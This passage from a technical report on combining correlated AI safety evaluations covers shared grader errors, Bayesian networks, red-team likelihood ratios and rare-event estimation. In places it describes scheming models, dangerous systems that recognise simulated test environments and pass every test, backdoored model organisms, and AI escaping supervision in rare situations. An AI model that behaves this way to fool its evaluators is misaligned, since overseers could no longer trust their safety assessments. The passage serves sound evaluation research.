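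Shared errors affect grading when the grader works out its own answer and compares it with the answer of the model under test. If both make the same mistake, the grader marks the wrong answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the grader's own company, and underrated more accurate ones.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o and models from the Claude and Gemini families on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while correlations between human forecasters are typically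 0.1 to 0.3.

The table gives effective numbers from three studies. The last is calculated from the reported correlation.

| Study | Models | Average correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Five small open models, each with two prompts | 0.21 | 3.5 of 10 |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 of 3 |
| Kohli | Nine models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 of 9 |
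| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three forecasters | 0.77 | 1.2 of 3 |

Some correlation is expected because many models get the same hard questions wrong. But Kohli found that question difficulty, measured by disagreement among people, explained at most about a third of the gap between the graders' actual accuracy and the accuracy that independent voting would achieve.

Using graders from different companies did not help much in Hossain and colleagues' experiments. The errors of leading models from different companies were about as correlated as those of three Gemini models. But the correlation between the errors of a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number of independent graders from 1.9 to 3.8.

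But a higher effective number does not guarantee better verdicts. On the same data, a majority vote of the three leading models in the table was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel of eleven. The small models' errors were more independent but much more common. On a safety dataset where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel was right 71.3% of the time, compared with 68.0% for the leading models. Hossain and colleagues also found that when errors were concentrated in a subgroup of graders, majority votes could get worse even as the average correlation fell.

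### Ten papers that rest on one assumption

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from AISI, examines a plan to have AI agents do most of the research on whether the next generation of models is safe. The agents' findings would go into an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly pursue a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that shared errors could make this assessment catastrophically wrong even if the agents are not sabotaging the work and every paper they write is correct to within its stated uncertainty.

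In their example, agents produce ten papers, each with some evidence that the new model is not scheming. As an illustrative number, suppose each paper's result is half as probable for a scheming model as for an acceptable one. If the papers are independent, together they divide the odds of scheming by 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. But all ten may assume the "persona selection model", a theory of where an AI system's behaviour comes from. More papers that assume the theory do not reduce the uncertainty about it, and if it is false, all ten may be worthless.

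Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of correlation:

- The agents share weights, training data and training methods, so they are likely to share biases.
- The human reviewers share biases as well, and errors that one reviewer misses are likely to escape the next.
- The research process relies on common assumptions, methods and concepts, whoever carries it out.

The measurements above support the point about agents, at least for question answering and grading. The rest of the paper's case is an argument without experiments of its own.

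Checking papers two at a time would not find all the dependence. Suppose three checks for a fault have four equally likely outcomes: only the first misses it, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each check then misses the fault half the time, and whether one misses it doesn't help predict whether another does, so every pairwise correlation is zero. Yet all three miss it 25% of the time, twice the 12.5% expected from independent checks. The effective number formula would wrongly count them as three independent results.

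Correlations can also change suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns "gradient hacking", or manipulating its own training. Every paper that had set this possibility aside would then fail at the same time, even if their errors had looked unrelated before. One reader replied to the paper by comparing this to mortgage securities before 2008. Analysts had estimated how defaults were correlated from years in which house prices only rose, and the estimates failed when prices fell. The reader doubted that better aggregation would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question how the problem was framed.

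Bowkis and colleagues propose several lines of research:

- Researchers could test whether AI agents combine correlated evidence properly, by having them predict sets of related events whose outcomes are known.
- An agent could condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies. Researchers would score these by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them.
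- New methods of supervising AI could take correlations into account when they recombine the parts of a large question. Researchers could try them with non-experts on problems where experts know the answer.
- One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

Condensing the research would leave fewer correlations to estimate, but any assumption shared by all the original papers would remain. A study based on the same assumption could predict their conclusions perfectly even if that assumption were wrong.

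Another reader objected that the paper exaggerates the danger of overconfidence. The reader argued that people know AI-generated research is unreliable and will discount it, perhaps treating millions of AI papers like thousands of human ones. Decision-makers would then stay close to what they believed before, and the main harm would be wasted effort. This may well happen, but a discount of that size could still be far too small. If the papers' errors had an average correlation of only 0.01, a million papers would provide at most as much evidence as 100 independent ones.

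A third reader, who tests physical systems such as robots, thought part of the problem was easier to solve than the paper suggests. Engineers in that field can measure how many of the relevant situations their tests have covered. The reader conceded that this doesn't help with combining correlated evidence.

### Weighting results with a covariance matrix

If evaluators know the correlations, they can include them in the weights. They put every variance and covariance in a table, the covariance matrix, and choose the weights that add up to 1 and give the combined estimate the smallest variance. For two results, the weight on the first is

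w₁ = (σ₂² − ρσ₁σ₂)/(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

When ρ = 0, this is inverse-variance weighting. In the earlier example of that method, two tests gave estimates of 60% and 70% for the same success rate, with standard errors of 2 and 4 percentage points.

| Correlation | Weight on the 60% result | Combined estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 62.0% | 1.8 points |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 60.0% | 2.0 points |
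| 0.8 | 1.33 | 56.7% | 1.8 points |
| 0.9 | 1.57 | 54.3% | 1.5 points |

If the second test's errors are twice as large as the first's, the second test adds nothing at a correlation of 0.5. At higher correlations its weight is negative, so when its result is 10 points above the first, the estimate is lower than either. If the errors nearly always go in the same direction, that gap suggests that both results are too high.

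That inference is only as reliable as the assumed correlation, and changing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.9 moves the estimate by almost 6 points. *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources* likewise found that the combined distribution is quite sensitive to the dependence between sources. Evaluators who know ρ only roughly can require the weights to be nonnegative, which here means using the first test alone whenever ρ is 0.5 or more. The number of correlations also grows quickly, from one for two evaluations to 45 for ten.

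### Modelling the shared cause

A Bayesian network is a diagram that directly represents the reason for a correlation. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows usually run from causes to effects. Each node has a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values. Safety engineers already use these networks, and Bowkis and colleagues mention them as a possible way to map correlations in evidence.

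Suppose a system has a 10% prior probability of being dangerous and passes ten tests, all in the same simulated office. An acceptable system always passes. A dangerous one has a 20% chance of recognising the office as a simulation, in which case it passes every test. Otherwise, it has a 50% chance of failing each test. The network has one node for danger, one for recognition and ten for the results.

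The probability that a dangerous system passes any one test is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%. An evaluator who treated the tests as independent would calculate the probability that it passes all ten as 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%, and would lower the probability of danger to 0.07%. In the network, the probability of ten passes is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5¹⁰, or 20.1%, and the probability of danger falls only to 2.2%.

More tests in the same office would hardly change this figure, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from dangerous systems that recognise the office. One pass in a different environment, which the system has a separate 20% chance of recognising, would lower the figure to 1.3%. Yet many evaluators might consider the correlation between results harmless, since it is only 0.17 for any two results from dangerous systems.

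The network requires an estimate of the chance of recognition instead of the correlation, and both are hard to know. After ten passes, the probability of danger would be 0.6% if the chance of recognition were 5%, and 5.3% if it were 50%.

### Favourable evidence that lowers confidence

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) uses a Bayesian network to study a two-part argument that a safety system would fail less than once in every 1,000 times it was needed. One part was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a formal verification, which checks that the software matches its specification.

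The tests depend on a correct "oracle", the method for deciding whether the software responded correctly, and the verification depends on a correct specification. If the specification is wrong, the oracle is more likely to be wrong too, so the two parts are not independent. Littlewood and Wright assumed that a wrong oracle never detects a failure and that any software passes verification against a wrong specification.

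In one example, either part alone left a 12% probability that the claim was false. Both together left 4.5%, but multiplying the two probabilities as if they were independent would give 1.4%. In another example, the tests alone left a 7.4% probability that the claim was false, and adding the verification reduced it only to 6.2%.

Sometimes the second part made things worse. In the most striking case, confidence in the claim developed as follows:

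| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| None | 80.0% |
| Successful verification only | 96.6% |
| 10,006 tests without failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.7% |

Verification alone increased confidence, but after the tests it raised the doubt from 0.04% to 3.3%. Under the example's assumptions, software written to a correct specification usually still has some tiny flaw, and verification almost always detects it, so less than 1% of such software passes. Software with a wrong specification always passes. A pass is therefore strong evidence of a wrong specification. It raised the probability that both the specification and the oracle were wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%, and if the oracle is wrong, 10,006 tests without failure are not evidence that the software works.

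Littlewood and Wright do not say whether such cases occur in practice. They note that some of the numbers are implausible, such as the initial near certainty that the specification was correct, and that their pessimistic assumptions may have strengthened the effect. But the same mechanism could plausibly affect AI evaluations. If even acceptable systems usually commit a few minor violations in an audit, finding none may mean that the grader is broken. Evaluators who used the same grader in earlier tests should then trust those results less.

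Even this simplified network had 12 adjustable numbers. Littlewood and Wright solved it algebraically. They warn that someone who only entered experts' estimates into a program could easily miss such behaviour.

### Pooling probabilities or pooling evidence

A decision-maker may receive only a final probability from each team of evaluators. A linear pool takes a weighted average of these probabilities. A logarithmic pool takes a weighted geometric average and rescales it, which for a yes-or-no question is the same as taking a weighted average of the log-odds. If one team puts the probability of danger at 2% and another at 30%, then with equal weights the linear pool gives 16% and the logarithmic pool gives 8.6%.

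With weights that add up to 1, neither pool can go outside the range of the individual probabilities. That may be a mistake when the teams have different evidence. Suppose three teams start from a 10% probability of danger and each arrives at 2%. Both pools give 2%, which is right if all the teams saw the same evidence. If their evidence was independent, the decision-maker should multiply the three likelihood ratios, and the probability falls to 0.07%. For cases in between, a reasonable formula is

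posterior odds = prior odds × (geometric average of the likelihood ratios)^k

where k is the effective number. This is exact when the evidence is Gaussian with equal variances and correlations. With three teams and a correlation of 0.5, k is 1.5 and the probability is 0.9%. The correct answer can therefore differ by a factor of almost 30, depending on a correlation that appears in none of the teams' reports. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, considers this dependence the main difficulty in combining expert opinions, and finds that in some cases it is possible only to set bounds on the effective number.

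Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, argue that people should combine the evidence behind the probabilities instead. In their example, Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 coin tosses and Beatrice has seen 3 in 10. Both estimate the chance of heads at 30%, but Ahmed's estimate should change much less after further tosses, and a pool of the two probabilities ignores this. If they saw different tosses, their combined evidence is 33 heads in 110. If they saw some of the same tosses, the overlap has to be subtracted:

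combined successes = r₁ + r₂ − shared successes

combined attempts = n₁ + n₂ − shared attempts

(Babic and colleagues also subtract any prior that the two people share, so that it counts only once.)

Suppose one team reports that an AI system succeeded in 60 of 100 task attempts and another reports 50 of 100, but both scores include the same 50 attempts, taken from the same log files, and 35 of those succeeded. The average of the two scores is 55%, but counting each attempt once gives 75 successes in 150 attempts, or 50%. The average is higher because it counts the shared attempts twice, and those succeeded more often than the rest.

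This method does not require estimating a correlation, but it requires access to the individual attempts. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that without the underlying evidence, their approach provides only a benchmark for which combinations are reasonable. The method also corrects only for shared data. If two teams share no attempts but use the same faulty scaffold, adding up their counts leaves that error in place.

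### Estimating the correlation

To estimate the correlation between two evaluations' errors, evaluators need many cases where they know the truth. This is feasible for graders, because people can label a few hundred items. For a dangerous capability, there may be only a handful of systems whose true ability anyone knows. If the estimated correlation from ten such systems is 0.5, the usual 95% interval runs from −0.19 to 0.86. Ten evaluations could then be equivalent to anywhere from 1.1 independent ones to ten or more. With 100 systems, the interval would be 0.34 to 0.63, and the ten evaluations would be equivalent to between 1.5 and 2.5 independent ones.

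The alternative is to ask experts to estimate the correlation. *Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) tested several ways of doing this and found that people's direct estimates varied less than those derived from other kinds of questions. Experience and training helped somewhat. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* (Winkler and Clemen, 2004) found that averaging estimates from several experts or several methods improved accuracy, though each additional one helped less.

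Since neither approach is precise, evaluators should repeat the calculation with several plausible correlations and report how much the answer changes. They can also choose new evaluations that are unlikely to share the errors of the existing ones. If the errors in ten results have a correlation of 0.5, an eleventh result of the same kind raises the effective number of results only from 1.82 to 1.83. An equally precise result with independent errors, perhaps from another team with its own tasks, scaffold and graders, raises it to 2.82.

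## What a clean test result says about rare harms

Evaluators often test a system for a serious harm and never see it. Before combining several such null results, they need to know how much evidence each one provides, which depends mainly on how rare the harm would be. A system that gives dangerous help in one conversation out of 10,000 would pass a test of 520 conversations 95% of the time. If it had a million conversations a day, it would give that help about 100 times daily.

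### The rule of three

If a system causes harm in a fraction p of independent trials, the probability of seeing no harm in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that would make such a clean result only 5% probable:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n log(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

upper limit ≈ 3/n

*If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (Hanley and Lippman-Hand, 1983) explained this "rule of three" to doctors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had treated more than 30 patients with an operation and not yet had a disaster. For 520 clean trials, the limit is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 12, the rule gives 25%, while the exact figure is 22%.

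The rule gives a limit, but many decisions also require a best estimate, which depends heavily on the prior when no harms have been observed. If every rate from 0 to 1 is considered equally plausible before testing, 520 clean trials leave an expected rate of about 0.19%. The Jeffreys prior, also commonly used by people who want to assume little, gives half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends putting all the available information into the prior. If earlier models from the same developer caused the harm about once in 10,000 trials, and an evaluator gives that record the weight of 10,000 trials, 520 clean trials lower the expected rate only from 0.0100% to 0.0095%.

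Upper limits are also awkward to combine. If ten tests for ten different harms each have 520 clean trials, adding up their 95% upper limits gives 5.7% for the total rate of harm, which assumes that every rate is at its limit at once. If the rates are independent and each has a uniform prior, the 95% upper limit for the total is only 3.0%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* also objects that the rule's pessimistic estimates compound when people combine them. Evaluators can avoid this by combining the full posterior distributions and then calculating a limit for the total.

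### How far a clean result changes the odds

An upper limit of 0.57% is reassuring if a dangerous system would cause harm in 1% of trials, but not if it would do so in 0.1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, expresses this as a likelihood ratio. Let q₁ be the probability that a trial produces harm if the system is dangerous, and q₀ the probability if it is acceptable. For n independent trials without harm,

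likelihood ratio = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, measures evidence in bits, where each bit halves or doubles the odds of danger. In the main examples, an acceptable system causes harm half as often as a dangerous one. The test has 520 prompts, like the benchmark AdvBench. If a dangerous system causes harm on 1% of prompts and an acceptable one on 0.5%, the likelihood ratio of a clean result is (0.99/0.995)⁵²⁰, or 0.073, which is 3.8 bits. A clean result would then lower the probability of danger from 10% to 0.8%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, or 0.38 bits, and the probability falls only from 10% to 7.9%.

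If exactly one trial produces harm, the likelihood ratio is

(q₁/q₀) × [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^(n − 1)

| Harm rate if dangerous | Harm rate if acceptable | No harms in 520 trials | One harm in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3.8 bits toward acceptable | 2.8 bits toward acceptable |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.38 bits toward acceptable | 0.63 bits toward dangerous |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.04 bits toward acceptable | 0.96 bits toward dangerous |

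Kaur calculates a crossing rate, the harm rate of the dangerous system at which finding no harms and finding one harm are equally strong evidence. For 520 prompts the crossing rate is 0.13%, and it is inversely proportional to the number of prompts. Above this rate, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harm, and Kaur uses this to argue that benchmarks are more informative than their critics claim.

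That comparison is less striking than it sounds. If the dangerous rate is 1%, a dangerous system would cause 5.2 harms on average in 520 trials and an acceptable one 2.6, so a single harm is also evidence that the system is acceptable, as Kaur acknowledges. A single harm is evidence of danger only when the dangerous rate is below about 0.27%, and a clean result outweighs that evidence only when the rate is also above 0.13%.

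Kaur's second boundary matters more for safety. To reduce the odds of danger by a factor of F, evaluators need roughly

n ≈ log(F)/(q₁ − q₀)

clean trials. A tenfold reduction takes 458 prompts if the dangerous rate is 1% and 4,602 if it is 0.1%. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can afford, a clean result cannot even halve the odds when the dangerous rate is below about one in 72,000. Evaluators then need another kind of evidence. The reduction they should aim for depends on how costly a wrong release would be.

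All these harm rates are assumptions. Kaur applies the formulas to eight existing test suites, but the only figure specific to each suite is its size. The factor of two between dangerous and acceptable systems is also assumed, and it limits the evidence of danger from one harm to one bit. If an acceptable system caused harm a hundredth as often as a dangerous one, a single harm could provide up to 6.6 bits, and the crossing rate would rise to 0.45%. Clean results would be weak evidence whatever factor was chosen. At a dangerous rate of 0.1%, even comparing with a perfectly harmless system gives a likelihood ratio of only 0.59.

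The formula also assumes independent trials. If a 520-prompt benchmark has 25 prompts from each template, and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the benchmark provides about as much information as 153 independent prompts. A clean result also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries to chatbots, and found that the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show whether the benchmarks resemble real attacks.

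### Discrimination and positive controls

The same formula applies to a red-team campaign if q₁ is the probability that the whole campaign elicits harm from a dangerous system and q₀ is the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. Kaur compares two hypothetical procedures that both succeed against 90% of dangerous systems.

Suppose two red-teaming procedures each succeed against 90% of unacceptable systems. The first also succeeds against 10% of acceptable systems. When it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 1/9, which is 3.2 bits of evidence that the system is acceptable. Getting as much evidence from a benchmark would take about 4,400 clean prompts if unacceptable systems cause harm on 0.1% of prompts and acceptable systems on 0.05%. The second procedure succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, perhaps because it counts minor violations that almost any system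 will commit under pressure. When it finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is only 0.1/0.15, or 2/3, so five independent campaigns that find nothing provide 2.9 bits, less than one such campaign with the first procedure. Its successes also provide almost no evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.85, or 1.06, compared with 9 for the first procedure.

The difference lies in discrimination, which is how well a procedure separates dangerous systems from acceptable ones. A success rate on dangerous systems alone does not measure this. Counting trials correctly also matters, because an expert who sends 100 prompts, adapting each to the previous reply, has run one campaign and not 100 independent trials. Kaur also found an unclear count in Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful responses to 4 of 328 prompts. The model had answered each prompt five times, but the card did not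 report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers could estimate the share of prompts that draw a harmful response, at 0.3% to 3.1%, but not the rate of harmful responses.

To measure q₁, evaluators need dangerous systems as positive controls. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such systems but almost never report how often their tests detect them. Medicine has the same problem. When a drug is reported to have had no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how many patients the researchers studied, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule of three accounts for the number of patients but holds only if the researchers would have noticed every case.

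Researchers can create positive controls by deliberately giving a model a fault. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes these "model organisms", including models with a hidden backdoor that makes them behave harmfully only after a trigger. If a procedure detected the fault in 9 out of 10 controls, the best estimate of q₁ would be 90%, but the 95% interval would run from 55% to almost 100%. With q₀ at 10%, a clean result would have a likelihood ratio of 1/9 if q₁ were 90%, but about 1/2 if q₁ were 55%. A few controls can therefore show that a test is useless, but not that it is very good.

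A control can also be unrealistically easy to catch. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes that a good model organism should show the planted behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and have outputs and internal activity that look natural. The earlier projects it compares all measured how often the planted behaviour appeared, but most checked little else. If a planted fault leaves obvious traces that a natural one would not, the measured q₁ will be too high. It will also be too high if the system under test recognises evaluations and the controls do not.

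q₀ is even harder to measure, because evaluators need systems they are confident are acceptable. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀ when no good estimate exists. This errs on the side of caution by making a clean result look like weaker evidence than it is.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Counting harms discards information about near misses. A model may refuse two requests in a test but would comply with one of them once in 100 attempts and with the other once in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, use such differences to forecast harms that a test was too small to contain. They measure each query's elicitation probability, the probability that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the harmful behaviour. They then estimate how high this probability will be for the riskiest query in a much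 larger deployment.

Their method comes from extreme value theory, the study of the highest or lowest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the highest value approaches one of three types as the number of values grows. Jones and colleagues assume the type called Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −log(−log p)

and assume that the fraction S of queries scoring above ψ shrinks exponentially among the highest scores:

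log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b, with a negative

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. One query in n exceeds the score at which S = 1/n, so the forecast is

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the elicitation probability of the riskiest query. If the fitted line puts p at 10⁻⁶ for the riskiest query in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the riskiest in 1,000, then −log₁₀ p has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. It should fall by another third to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 0.2%, and by a third again to about 1.8 for 100,000 queries, a probability of 1.7%.

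The main tests used 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude wrote 100,000 queries for each question, and the researchers used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others would be. To avoid sampling billions of answers, they calculated the probability of one specific harmful sentence directly from the model's word probabilities.

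Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. They were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If the 1.7 average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by well over three orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

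In a smaller, more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the key piece of information appeared anywhere in them. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But the elicitation probabilities had to be high enough to measure with 100 to 500 answers per query, so this result is weak evidence about much rarer harms.

The team never extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and it assumed that deployment queries would come from the same distribution as test queries. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines what happens when the method's assumptions fail. The straight line tends to overestimate the highest score if the tail of the scores is lighter than exponential, and underestimates it if the tail is heavier. Noise in the highest test scores usually pushes the forecast upward,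 which may help explain why most of Jones and colleagues' errors were overestimates.

The most dangerous failure occurs when deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. In Schwarzer and Niekum's example, one prompt in 100 million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts would probably contain none, while a deployment of ten billion would contain about 100. If scores on common prompts carry little information about the rare ones, no choice of cutoff score can help.

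Schwarzer and Niekum also tried the method on real prompts labelled toxic in the WildChat dataset, scoring each by the probability that the model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest score for all eleven models. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low even though the deployment set had only about eight times as many prompts as the test set. They propose training models to make the forecasts accurate, which reduced the squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings. This training presumably works only for the kinds of rare input that the training data include.

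### Estimating small probabilities directly

Estimating an elicitation probability of one in 100,000 by repeated sampling may take about a million answers, as Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. But sampling only one answer can be very misleading. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most probable answer was harmful for 1.6% of the questions, but 74% of the questions led to at least one harmful answer when the model answered each one 10,000 times at random.

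Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, sample k answers from this version, and correct for the change:

estimated probability of harm = (1/k) Σ h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the answer's probability under the original model, and q(x) is its probability under the unsafe version. If a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 2 under the unsafe version, each occurrence counts as 1/5,000. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling.

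Angell and colleagues also showed that the chance of a harmful answer can depend heavily on wording. Microsoft's model Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia, but a 19% chance with the worst of 25 rewordings. They successfully predicted the worst case among queries they had set aside. But they had randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 questions between the test and the simulated deployment, so the deployment contained no new kinds of question.

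*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends importance sampling to much rarer events by retraining the model's weights to make the event more common. The paper checks its estimates against known probabilities as low as one in a billion. For one group of events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling. The largest model tested had only about 2.6 billion parameters. If the modified model almost never produces some of the original model's harmful answers, most importance sampling estimates will be too low, and the samples will not show what is missing.

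Liu and colleagues generate many answers with the original model rather than a modified one. They pause at intervals to copy partial answers that seem to be heading toward harm and drop some of the others, adjusting the weight on each partial answer so that the total probability stays the same. The estimate is right on average whichever partial answers they copy, but a single estimate can still be far off. A method that returned zero 99 times out of 100, and 100 times the true probability the other time, would also be right on average.

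*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared several methods on events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the event often returned zero for the rarest events, while another method consistently overestimated them. Parulekar and Liu's own method was usually the most accurate when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but the method that overestimated did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. An estimate of zero from any of these methods is a null result, so evaluators need to use positive controls to check that the method would have detected the event if it could occur.

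Outside evaluators usually see only a model's answers. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only those answers to estimate how likely a rare event is, by splitting it into stages. If one prompt in ten leads to a long answer, and one in ten of those to a much longer one, then after five such stages the probability is one in 100,000. They applied this method to excessively long answers from GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompts came from an artificial distribution, so they warn against reading the results as rates in real use. The method requires behaviour that varies in degree, as length does.

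The hardest harms to estimate may come without warning. AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* lists low-probability estimation as an open problem partly because an AI system trying to escape supervision might misbehave only in the rare situations where supervision will fail. Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) looks for methods that could work even when nobody can find an input that triggers the harm. They fit a distribution to a model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculate how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the harmful output. This is the method that consistently overestimated the probability of rare events in Parulekar and Liu's comparison, which covered only the next word predicted by models with one to four layers.

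## Allowing for a mistaken theory of the evaluation

If 520 trials produce no harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is 0.57%. That holds only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use, and if the grader notices harm when it occurs. Evaluators can't be certain of either, and running more tests of the same kind doesn't make them more certain. As harmless results accumulate, the calculated risk eventually falls below the chance that the theory behind it is wrong. A realistic estimate of the risk has to include that chance.

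### The chance that an argument is unsound

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, analysed this problem for catastrophes such as asteroid impacts and accidents in particle colliders. If a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that is the probability if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the overall probability is

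P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if the argument is flawed. The second term is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the report's own figure.

Flaws of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many serious errors never lead to a retraction. They also examine a safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider that put the risk of one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. The analysis took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of being wrong.

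The argument did contain a flaw. It relied on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth or other bodies in space, but nobody could have survived to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected estimate was still tiny, so the flaw was harmless. A physicist later spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) objects that such a number means little when the chance of an error in the estimate is so much larger.

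Ord and colleagues divide an argument into a background theory, a model of the particular case and the calculations, to make the chance of a flaw easier to estimate. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the explosion reached 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. In an AI evaluation, the theory might be that systems try equally hard in tests and in use, and the model might be a simulated company network. The calculations would include the scoring script, and debugging it would not correct a mistake in the theory or the model.

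Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a flaw could just as well mean the true risk is lower, but only for moderate probabilities. When the estimate is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher, so allowing for a flaw raises the estimate. The same reasoning lowers estimates very close to certainty.

### Clean tests under a theory that may fail

Suppose that evaluators run k tests, and that each would miss a dangerous system with probability m, independently of the others, if the evaluation theory is right. With probability δ, the theory is wrong in a way that makes every test come out clean, perhaps because dangerous systems recognise the test environment. If acceptable systems always pass, the likelihood ratio of k clean results is

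likelihood ratio = (1 − δ)mᵏ + δ

With m = 0.1, k = 3 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05, or about 0.051. An evaluator who ignored δ would use 0.001. The table shows the resulting probability of danger, starting from 10%.

| Clean tests | Theory certainly right | One fault affects every test | Separate faults in each test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.66% | 0.23% |
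| 3 | 0.011% | 0.56% | 0.034% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.55% | 0.0007% |

In the last column, the theory behind each test fails independently. Each test then misses a dangerous system with probability 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05, or 14.5%, and three tests all miss it with probability 0.145³, or about 0.003. (Student-t errors also allow for a badly wrong result, but in their usual form they treat each test's error as separate, as this column does.)

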